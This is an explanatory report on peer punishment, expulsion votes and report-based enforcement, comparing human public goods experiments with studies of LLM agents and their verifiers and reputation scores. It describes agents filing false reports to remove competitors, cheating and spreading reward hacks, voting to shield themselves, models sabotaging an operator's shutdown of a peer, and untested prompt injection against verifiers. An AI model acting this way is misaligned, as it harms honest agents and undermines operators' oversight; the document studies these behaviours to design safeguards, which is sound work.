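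Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see one another's contributions and can pay one token to take three from someone else. If the others spend four tokens, they cancel the free-rider's gain of 12. If they spend five, the free-rider ends with 29, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. In the deterrence condition from the start of this report, p is 1 because everyone can see the contributions, and spending five tokens makes the penalty F equal to 15. Free-riding is then profitable unless the chance q that the others respond is at least 12/15, or 80 percent. If they spend ten tokens, q only needs to be 40 percent.

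But punishment is expensive. The three contributors must spend five tokens between them, so they face the second-order free-rider problem. Each token spent on punishment also leaves the group four tokens poorer, one from the punisher and three from the target. Full cooperation earns the group 48 tokens a round more than no cooperation, so spending 12 tokens a round on punishment would cancel that gain.

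### What people did with the power

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied a closely related problem, in which eight people draw on a shared resource instead of paying into a pot. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine a member, and some could do both. The researchers compared what each group got from the resource with the most it could have got.

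| Powers | Share of the maximum return | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| Repeated talk only | 73% | 73% |
| Talk, plus fines that the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could fine but not talk used fines so heavily that they ended up poorer than groups with no powers. Groups that had talked and then adopted fines hardly needed them. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, since others had the same choice and rejected fines. But the gap between 9 and 90 percent is large enough to suggest that fines work much better when they enforce an agreement members have already made.

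In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), each group played the four-player game with 20 tokens for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that stayed together, players contributed about 90 percent of their tokens in the last round with punishment and less than a fifth in the last round without it.

In a group that stays together, punishing someone can benefit the punisher, because the target may contribute more next time. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) removed that motive by reshuffling 240 students after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If a free-rider reformed, only strangers could benefit. Even so, 84 percent of the students paid to punish someone at least once, and about three-quarters of the punishments went from an above-average contributor to a below-average one. Fehr and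 Gächter attributed this largely to anger at free-riders. Anger may therefore solve much of the second-order problem for people, but designers of AI agents cannot assume that their agents have any equivalent.

### Punishing the wrong player

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with 1,120 people in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some cities, players punished those who had contributed more than themselves about as heavily as free-riders. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Some of it looked like revenge by free-riders against those they suspected of punishing them.

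Revenge is a bigger problem when players know who punished them. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a third stage in which players could punish whoever had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. If each reply uses as many tokens as the original, a player who spends one token on punishment can expect to lose another 0.75 to retaliation, nearly doubling the total loss. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that had no power to punish.

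Hiding the punisher's identity would prevent targeted revenge, but it would also protect players who abuse the power. Adding a second form of punishment may not help either. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, simulated a population with both individual punishers and a common punishment fund. Under some conditions, the two cancelled each other out and the free-riders took over.

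### Expulsion by vote

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) replaced fines with expulsion by vote in *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds, and after each round members could vote to expel anyone whose contribution they disliked. A majority vote moved that player to a second group, where players received half as many tokens. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent.

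The four-player game helps to explain why expulsion is so effective. Suppose an expelled player still gets 20 tokens a round but loses access to the pot. Free-riding earns it 12 extra tokens once, but every later round outside the group costs it 12, because it earns 20 instead of 32. With n rounds left and a chance q of expulsion, free-riding pays only if

12 > q × n × 12

which means that q × n has to be below 1. Ten rounds from the end, a 10 percent chance of expulsion already cancels the gain. In the last round, even certain expulsion has no effect. An AI agent that stops running when its task is finished is always close to its last round, so the threat may have little influence on it. Expulsion would still incapacitate the agent, in the sense used earlier, if the vote came in time.

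Voters in this game also have a reason not to expel honest members. If three players expel a fourth who contributes everything, each of the three earns 24 tokens instead of 32. They lose nothing by expelling a free-rider, because it contributed nothing.

The incentives reverse when members compete for a fixed supply. The agents in the DeepMind experiment drew on one pool of 71 problems, so each agent expelled would have left more problems for the rest. A vote would have rewarded agents for expelling their best competitors, whether or not they had misbehaved. The success of expulsion in public goods experiments is therefore weak support for giving the same vote to agents that compete with one another.

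### Ostrom's principles

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the durable ones shared. Three of them concern the powers discussed here:

- Members' say over rules (the third principle): most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
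- Monitoring (the fourth): the people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Graduated sanctions (the fifth): penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

The sixth principle calls for cheap and quick ways to settle disputes, which do much of what an appeal does. The other four concern who belongs to the community, whether the rules suit local conditions, whether outside authorities let the community govern itself, and how small organisations fit into larger ones.

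Monitoring often took little effort in these communities because people could do it during their ordinary work. Where farmers took turns with irrigation water, the farmer waiting for the next turn had good reason to watch the one whose turn was ending. Prover-beta found the fake proofs in a similar way, after it lost a problem it had been working on.

A small first penalty limits the harm from a mistaken accusation and gives the offender a reason to start following the rules again. In the communities Ostrom described, offenders also learned from it that others were watching. But she based her principles on what surviving communities had in common, so a new group that adopts them may still fail, particularly a group of AI agents that might last only an hour.

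### Models that prefer rewards

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to have sanctions, adapting a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model each joined one of two groups. Only one group let members spend a token to reduce another member's total by three tokens or raise it by one. The agents could not talk, and the researchers shuffled their labels every round so that no agent could single out a particular opponent later.

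| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models in the study contributed less on average than the conventional ones. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions, and its stated reason for giving nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff.

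Llama 3.3 contributed as much as people did but used about one punishment for every 17 rewards, while people used five punishments for every three rewards. The threat of punishment does not seem to have sustained Llama's contributions. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from three to one, Llama's average contribution was 18.8, almost unchanged. It should have fallen if the threat mattered, though this check was a single run.

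Rewards destroy no tokens, an advantage over punishment that the comparison with people obscures. A reward moves one token from one player to another, whereas a punishment token destroys four. If nobody in this game contributes or punishes, each player earns 40 tokens a round. Agents running o3-mini on its high setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have raised their earnings to about 47.5, but they earned 37. Punishment accounts for the gap, and they would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished. Although this too was a single run, the result resembles those of the human groups that could fine each other but not talk.

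Some agents also cited the risk of retaliation as a reason for their choices. GPT-4o classified the explanations that the most cooperative models gave for punishing or rewarding, and 31 percent mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation. The shuffled labels prevented agents from targeting whoever had punished them, so these agents may have been repeating what people say about punishment instead of working out what could happen in the game.

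Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not run a version in which no group had sanctions, so their results cannot show how much the sanctions raised contributions. Models that tend to contribute may also tend to join the group that sounds more cooperative.

### When punishment lowered contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier, did compare the game with and without punishment. Its author, Po Han Teo, used the four-player rules above and six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The option to punish raised people's average contribution in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but it lowered the models' contributions slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

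Part of the reason is that the models did not have the problem that punishment solves for people, which is declining contributions. Without punishment, people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give about 0.9 fewer each round as they see others free-riding. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and in the last round they were still giving between 8 and 16 tokens, although they could have given more.

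Badly aimed punishment also increased the loss from contributing. At three of the six model sizes, players that contributed more received more punishment. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each extra token a player contributed brought it about 0.6 more punishment. A player already loses 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes, after getting its own share back, so punishment at least doubled that loss.

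This looks like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found, but revenge does not explain it, because agents that received more punishment in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. Teo also called the same penalty a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", but the label had no consistent effect on contributions.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, aimed more of its punishment at low contributors, as people usually do. Larger or newer models might use the power to punish better, but one model size is weak evidence, and Teo warns that the targeting results were unstable. His software also counted a punishment decision as zero whenever it could not read it, so the models may have punished more than he recorded.

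Agents can respond to penalties when the prompt tells them how to behave. In the preliminary study *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), each agent received a strategy in plain language and followed it without error. When the prompt stated high punishment costs, every agent moved to a cooperative strategy. This is evidence that models can act on stated payoffs, but it provides little evidence about whether they would punish a free-rider without being told to.

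### Voting to exile a peer

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery. Each needs seven units of fish a round and leaves permanently if it runs out of savings. The agents discuss their situation, write laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and runs every round. Laws can limit catches, move money between agents or exile a member, so the agents can expel a peer by majority vote.

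Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, from four companies. When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of communities with laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of those without laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. In the harshest version, the fishery could eventually feed only four agents. Only 2.5 percent of communities with laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, and none without laws did.

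The agents in these communities often proposed exile and almost never approved it. Of 2,171 proposals across all versions, about 17 percent (367) would have exiled an agent named in the preview. Roughly six of those passed, or 1.6 percent, compared with 35 percent of proposed catch limits.

Voters supported exile more when they could not see who would be exiled. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and replayed the vote with different timings. The law received 8 percent of the votes when the preview named a victim who would leave at once, and 55 percent when it would exile someone only in a future crisis. The gap remained when voters saw the full program, and most of them described the removal in their own words, so ignorance of the law's effect cannot explain it.

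Designers could use this result, because agents that hesitate to expel a named colleague may agree in advance to expel anyone who breaks a general rule, much as Ostrom's successful groups agreed on fines before they needed them. But a faction could use the same tendency to pass a harmless-looking rule that it knows will soon remove a particular rival.

Voters also protected themselves. In seven of the eight models, an agent was more likely to support its own exile bill when the preview named a peer than when it named the agent itself. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85 percent of its own bills in the first case and 3 percent in the second. An agent that faces expulsion should probably not vote on it, at least in a small group where one vote can decide the outcome.

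When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every exile bill became law, but only 15 percent of communities survived intact, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Starting the community with a treasury of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 percent, and the agents almost stopped proposing exile because they could share out the reserve instead.

These votes are an imperfect test of enforcement, because exile in the fishery was mainly a response to hunger. A model that refuses to exile an innocent peer might still vote out a cheat. In one set of ballots, a note saying that removal required due process reduced voters' willingness to approve exile more than a note saying that the exiled agent would not survive. The voters may have noticed that no hearing had taken place, which would be a good reason to vote no.

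Other published experiments suggest that models are reluctant to act against peers. Rehm cites work in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model, though they gained nothing obvious by protecting it. If that tendency is common, agents with the power to expel a peer may not use it, and some may try to stop a human from expelling one.

### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

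The most widely reported case of agents with the power to vote out a peer is one of the weakest as evidence. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that Emergence AI ran for 15 days with ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Agents could die by running out of energy or by a vote at the town hall, where a proposal needed 70 percent approval.

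*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, reports 683 crimes in the town that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. All ten of the town's agents were alive at the end and it had created no new ones, so the council cannot have voted to kill anyone. With ten voters, any four can block an expulsion, and agents that have committed crimes themselves have little reason to set a precedent for expelling offenders. The ten GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote, and all died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

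The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town recorded no crimes, and 98 percent of the votes on its 58 proposals were in favour. A council that agrees to almost everything might also agree to a false accusation, but this one never had to vote on one.

In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues counted 237 violations, of which two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216. The council voted to remove Mira, with Mira casting the deciding vote. It wrote in its diary that this was the only act left to it that "preserves coherence". The removal was therefore closer to a resignation than to peers sanctioning an unwilling offender.

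Crime in the mixed town levelled off later in the run, by which time seven of the ten agents had died. The vote might have helped, but the published accounts do not separate deaths by vote from deaths by lack of energy. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237. Each published result comes from one run that the company chose as representative, with cheaper versions of the models. No town ran without the vote for comparison. Both accounts say the findings are not causal claims about the models.

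One technical finding is better supported because the researchers could check it against the simulation's records. They used a language model to look for deception in what agents said, and it flagged some agents that had truthfully reported a theft or an arson attack. In the mixed town, only 12 of its 28 flags proved correct. Automatically penalising every flagged agent would have punished some agents for truthful reports.

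### Which human results carry over

Like people in the human experiments, some conventional models join the group with sanctions and contribute generously, but the mechanism is different. People contribute more because others will pay to punish them if they don't. Llama 3.3 contributed just as much when punishment became weaker, and Qwen 2.5 contributed slightly less when punishment was available. Designers therefore have little evidence that peer punishment, as used in the human experiments, will discipline agents.

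The human failures carry over to AI agents more readily. Agents in several of these experiments punished generous players or spent more on punishment than cooperation had earned, and most models in the fishery voted to protect themselves. Retaliation has not carried over so far, but neither of the public goods experiments let an agent find out who had punished it and punish that agent in return, which agents with memories and stable names could do.

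Cinyabuguma and colleagues achieved near-perfect cooperation by letting players expel one another, but this has not been tested in AI agents. A direct test would let models vote out free-riders in the same public goods game, then repeat the game with players that compete for a fixed supply. The fishery votes suggest that models would rarely vote to expel a named peer, though they might do so more often if the peer had clearly cheated.

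Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's advice to combine talk with sanctions has more support. The agents in the fishery could talk and make their own laws, and they did better with laws when food was plentiful, although that result is statistically fragile. In the two public goods experiments, where punishment helped little, the agents could not talk. Their poor results may therefore be due to this as well as to the models.

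These results depend heavily on the model. In the same game, average contributions ranged from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 18.7 for Llama 3.3, and the direction of punishment reversed between two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Those models date from 2024 or January 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Behaviour also depends on the other agents present. In Emergence AI's mixed town, agents running on Grok broke the rules in 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent in a town with only Grok agents, though again in a single run.

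Wording affects agents' decisions a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, with an "accountable" group and an "independent" one, the share of o1-mini's decisions that were free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent, while Llama's barely changed. In the fishery, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own exile from 2.5 to 91 percent. An operator, or another agent that can write to the voters, could decide many such votes by choosing the wording that voters see.

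## Removing agents on peer reports, and false reports

The agents in Rehm's fishery almost never approved the exile of a named peer, but exile there needed a majority vote. A designer can instead let a single report remove the agent it names. In the DeepMind experiment, that power would have let prover-beta expel the cheats, but it would also have let the cheats expel prover-beta.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested what language models do with such a power. Agents that broke other norms also filed false reports against agents that had not broken the norm, and some did so openly to get rid of competitors. Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules for when to remove a reported agent.

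### Three competitions with a report button

The agents competed for 15 rounds in one of three simulations:

- Advertising: each agent promotes a product by writing one post a round. A language model plays 64 users, who each pick one post or none, and an agent's score is the number of users who pick its post. The norms come from Meta's advertising policies and include a ban on deceptive claims.
- Chatbots: the system pairs agents at random and gives both the same user request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer, and a leaderboard shows each agent's record. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
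- Fishery: each agent takes up to 100 fish a round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The remaining fish reproduce, but the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 are left. The norms come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

A report names a target and gives a written reason. An agent can report as many others as it likes in a round, but each of them only once. All agents see a list of banned agents, but not who reported them.

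Half the agents were norm-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt finetuned some of these, training an existing model further on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. The examples had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports, but such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The other norm-breakers received one of three prompts, from mildest to bluntest: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that they could eliminate competitors through the enforcement system, or an instruction to use the report tool to do so. The study tested these four kinds of norm-breaker in three simulations, making 12 settings.

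### When every report removes its target

Under the simplest rule, which the study calls Naive, any report permanently removes the agent it names. When the bad agents were finetuned, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot simulations.

Such a rule deters almost no agents, because it makes an honest agent's chance of a wrongful penalty (r in the deterrence condition) close to a violator's chance of a deserved one (p × q). Even a small gain then makes a violation worthwhile.

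Some bad agents explained their motives in their written reasoning. One reported a rival because its post about a speaker might take away customers. Another wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent private messages that threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third agent. There was probably more abuse than these explanations show, because an agent can report a rival for strategic reasons without writing them down.

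Agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also made false reports and behaved much like the main study's agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen3. Raising the amount of bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples produced more false reports. Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no clear difference, perhaps because a false report is useful in a competition of any size, or because the models cannot adjust their strategy to the amount of competition.

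The chatbot prompt may have encouraged some of the false reports. In early trials the agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added an instruction to consider both how to climb the leaderboard and whether the last opponent had broken a norm. Pairing the two comes close to suggesting that agents file false reports to climb. Good agents received the same instruction and filed fewer false reports, so the instruction cannot explain the difference between the two types, but it may have increased false reports overall.

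### Why the fishery was different

Finetuned bad agents reported mostly real violators in the fishery, and Naive worked much better there. This is probably because accurate reports were also more profitable than false ones.

The lake replaces at most 225 fish a round, which happens when 1,500 remain after the catch. If 16 agents share it, each can take about 14 fish a round without shrinking the stock. Removing an agent that keeps to this limit saves about 14 fish a round, while removing one that takes the maximum saves 100. If all 16 took the maximum, the fishery would close in the second round. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by reporting the heaviest fishers.

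In advertising, by contrast, a rival that wins ten users takes them from the same pool of 64 whether its post is honest or deceptive, so removing an honest rival helps just as much as removing a deceptive one. The same was true of the fixed pool of problems in the DeepMind experiment.

The fishery's incentives did not restrain every agent. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed false reports there far more often than the finetuned agents did, and they removed so many others that the simulation collapsed within three rounds. Their prompt described the world as a zero-sum contest, and they acted as if it were one, even though restraint would have benefited them. Designers can make accurate reports more rewarding, but they can't count on every agent to recognise that benefit.

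### Checking the report

Under the rule called Checked, each report goes to a verifier, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the agents' model. The verifier receives the norms, the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds and the accuser's reason. It outputs 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and the accused agent is removed only if the output is 1.

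Checked does not penalise an agent whose report fails, so the agent can try again in the next round. Suppose the verifier wrongly confirms 5 percent of false reports, and its errors are independent. A good agent that faces one false report a round for 14 rounds then has about a 51 percent chance of being removed (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The chance is lower if the verifier reads similar posts each time, because it will tend to repeat the same judgement. Several accusers could also report the same agent at once, which would raise the chance of removal.

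Backfire addresses repeated attempts by removing the accuser whenever the verifier rejects a report. This quickly removes an agent that lies often, but it also removes agents for honest mistakes. If each report from an honest agent has a 5 percent chance of rejection, the agent has a 40 percent chance of being removed within ten reports, so the honest agents that report most often run the greatest risk.

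A smaller penalty for rejected reports could still deter some false ones. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which studies collusion among physical agents such as robots, requires a reporter to stake a deposit. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of success and removing a rival is worth 100, a deposit of about 5.3 cancels the expected gain. The scheme rewards accurate reports only if they arrive before the damage, so reporters cannot profit from waiting, as *qui tam* relators sometimes can. Its security analysis assumes that agents maximise their payoff, which poorly describes the agents that wrecked the fishery.

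Some bad reports come from broken agents. Johnson would quarantine such an agent without recording an offence. Backfire cannot distinguish broken agents from dishonest ones because it depends only on whether the verifier accepted the report.

### Giving each reporter a score

RepVote and EscRepVote keep a reputation score for each agent, which estimates how likely its next report is to be valid. Under RepVote the score is

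ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a new agent the record of one with two confirmed reports and one rejected report, so its score starts at 2/3, or 0.667.

When one agent reports another, the system adds the accuser's score to a running total of suspicion against the accused. Once the total reaches 0.667, the verifier examines the accused and removes it if the report is confirmed. The system then updates the score of every agent that contributed to the total and resets the total to zero. A single report from a new agent can trigger this check, but cannot remove the accused without it.

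EscRepVote makes each rejected report more expensive than the one before:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

With k = 3, the first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. An agent whose reports were all false and all rejected would score as follows.

| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
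| 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/21 = 0.10 |

Under EscRepVote, false reports lower an agent's score and so reduce its influence. After two false reports, it would take four such agents to trigger a check in one round. But suspicion accumulates over rounds, so a dishonest agent can still force a check alone by repeating its accusation for four rounds, or for seven after three false reports.

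The formula gives the least protection at the start. An agent with a clean record can report every competitor in the same round, and each report is enough to trigger a check. If the verifier wrongly confirms 5 percent of them, an attack on 20 innocent rivals removes one on average. The accuser's score then falls sharply, so it can do this only once, and under Backfire it would lose its place as well.

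Both reputation rules remove an agent only when others report it for breaking a norm, not for making false reports. This protects honest reporters who make mistakes, but it also lets a known liar keep competing.

A system can also score agents without a central verifier. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent judges the work it receives and collects reports from other agents, giving more weight to those that have been more credible. The scores use the same family of probability distributions as RepVote. There is no single verifier to fool, but every agent has to do some of the checking.

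### Mixing true reports with false ones

A dishonest agent can protect its RepVote score by also reporting real violators, which Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. If it files two true reports for every false one, its score stays at 0.667 however long it continues. For example, after 20 true and 10 false reports, the score is 22/33.

Under EscRepVote, each additional false report takes more true reports to offset than the one before. Keeping the score at 0.667 after f false reports takes 2f true reports under RepVote and 3f(f + 1) under EscRepVote.

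| False reports | True reports needed under RepVote | True reports needed under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote and keep its starting score, but only nine under EscRepVote. Tripling the penalty for each false report without making it grow would allow 42. With that fixed penalty, the score of an agent whose reports are half false would settle near 0.25, whereas under EscRepVote it would keep falling towards zero.

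Laundering also requires real violators to report. They were easy to find in these simulations because half the agents were norm-breakers. On a platform where few agents break the rules, a dishonest agent would struggle to find the six violations it needs to report for its first lie, and those reports would still be useful.

The rising penalty for false reports eventually affects honest agents too. Under EscRepVote, if a reporter is right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are evenly spread, its score first falls below 0.667 at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports, and stays below from the seventh. This hardly matters in a 15-round game, but a platform that runs for months would have to forgive old mistakes. It would also have to decide how quickly to forgive them, because a dishonest agent could wait for its record to clear.

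An agent also loses reputation, as though it had lied, when it correctly reports a subtle violation that the verifier misses. The score therefore measures agreement with the verifier, which is a very small model, and an agent that detects more than the verifier does may end up with less influence than one that reports only obvious offences.

### How the five rules compared

A good rule removes many violators and few compliant agents. To measure both at once, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give over the same range. The result is the normalised AUC (area under the curve), where 1 is no better than chance and higher is better. A rule that steadily removes 60 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant agents scores 3.

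The table gives the averages over eight runs, with the best result in each setting in bold.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, hint at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Advertising, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
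| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, hint at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
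| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its scores ranged from 1.77 to 4.47. Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other rule, but its scores ranged from 0.72 to 6.83. It did best when the prompt encouraged bad agents to abuse the report tool, because it removed each agent whose false report was rejected. It did worst with finetuned chatbots, where it was less accurate than removing agents at random.

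Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. That seems right for these settings, and most designers won't know. But if an operator already knows that its agents are making many crude accusations, Backfire would remove those agents faster.

Even a very small verifier helped a great deal. Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and tied in the other, and it had the best score of all in two. Designers who can add only one safeguard should probably choose a verifier.

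Small differences between scores mean little. In a separate test of the constant k, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with its usual value of 3 in nine of the same settings, using four runs each. The score for finetuned advertisers was 3.40 instead of 2.76, and the score for chatbots told to win was 3.13 instead of 3.93. A value of 3 did best in six of the nine settings and a value of 1 in none, so it seems worth making the penalty for a false report larger than the reward for a true one, though the best exact value is much less certain.

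The measure also does not show how many violators remain. A rule that consistently removes 10 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant agents scores 5, while a rule that removes 60 and 20 percent scores only 3. An operator of a dangerous system might well prefer the second rule, because the first leaves 90 percent of violators in place. EscRepVote removed violators more slowly than its rivals in some settings. But by the end of the advertising simulation with agents told to win, it had removed as large a share of violators as Backfire and only about half as large a share of compliant agents.

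### What verification cost

Reputation scores can save work by keeping weak accusations away from the verifier. EscRepVote used fewer verifier tokens than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. Its token use ranged from 0.63 to 1.71 times that of Checked, while Backfire's ranged from 0.14 to 1.97 times.

The savings appeared mostly in the advertising and chatbot simulations. In the fishery, EscRepVote cost more than Checked in three of the four settings, possibly because a rule that keeps more agents in the game leaves more of them to file reports.

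These costs are low in absolute terms because the verifier is small. Enforcing a norm against plagiarism or misleading research would require a far more capable verifier, perhaps with access to outside records, so each unnecessary check would waste much more money. Reputation scores could save more on those norms, but they would also depend on less reliable verdicts.

### Penalties that the agents did not know about

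Agents learned from their prompts that a report might get its target banned, but not that they could lose their own place or reputation for making a false one. They could see who had been banned but were not told why, so they had little chance of learning this rule from experience.

The results are therefore much better evidence about filtering than about deterrence. Backfire stopped liars by removing them, and EscRepVote by giving their later reports less weight. If the prompts had explained the penalties, some bad agents might have reported more carefully or laundered their scores on purpose. Honest agents might also have stopped reporting under Backfire to protect themselves. A version of the experiment that announced each rule in advance would show which effect is larger. It would also be closer to real platforms, which usually have to publish their rules.

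### A judge that hears only the accuser

The verifier reads the accuser's argument but gets no response from the accused. Under every rule except Naive, a false accuser therefore succeeds by persuading a very small model. The prompts that encouraged abuse told agents to make their reports look reasonable. An accuser could also hide instructions to the verifier in the reason it gives, and a violator could hide similar instructions in its posts. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test these attacks.

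Showing the verifier only the accused agent's actions, without the accuser's reason, would block one of these routes. It would also make real violations harder to find, because a good report identifies the evidence. Designers could instead let the accused agent reply, or pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. None of the five rules includes an appeal, although each can permanently remove an agent based on the judgment of a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

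The results table also relies on imperfect verdicts. GPT-5-mini, which was used afterwards to determine which agents had broken a norm, missed 20 to 24 percent of the violators that a stronger model found, so some removals that the study counts as wrongful were probably justified.

### Agents that change sides

In the simulations, each agent is good or bad from the start, but the five converts in the DeepMind run looked honest until they saw others cheat unpunished. Experiments on coding agents suggest that such changes are common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that a single accepted cheat spread through teams of agents that seldom cheated when working alone. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record.

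A peer's honest example can reduce cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because one test contradicted the instructions. When a scripted teammate stayed silent, 62.9 percent cheated. The share rose to 66.2 percent when the teammate said it had cheated, and fell to 55.7 percent when it said it had left the test failing and explained why. The models differed widely, and peers influenced only those that otherwise cheated sometimes but not always.

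A reputation score based on past reports may be a poor guide to an agent that has just started breaking norms. The agent keeps its good score and can use it against agents that object. The study's accuracy measure also doesn't account for the change, because it counts an agent as a violator for the whole run if it breaks a norm even once.

Removing violators early might protect more than their immediate victims, because agents that could still either comply or violate would see fewer bad examples. Removing an honest agent by mistake would deprive them of a good example. The simulations did not measure either effect.

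### When nobody reports

All five rules depend on agents volunteering reports, and a reputation formula has no input if they stay silent. How often agents speak up varies widely between models. When the scripted teammate in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues admitted to cheating, Claude models mentioned it in about 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, and the other models in 0 to 20 percent. A designer who tested a reporting system on Claude could badly overestimate how well it would work with another company's agents.

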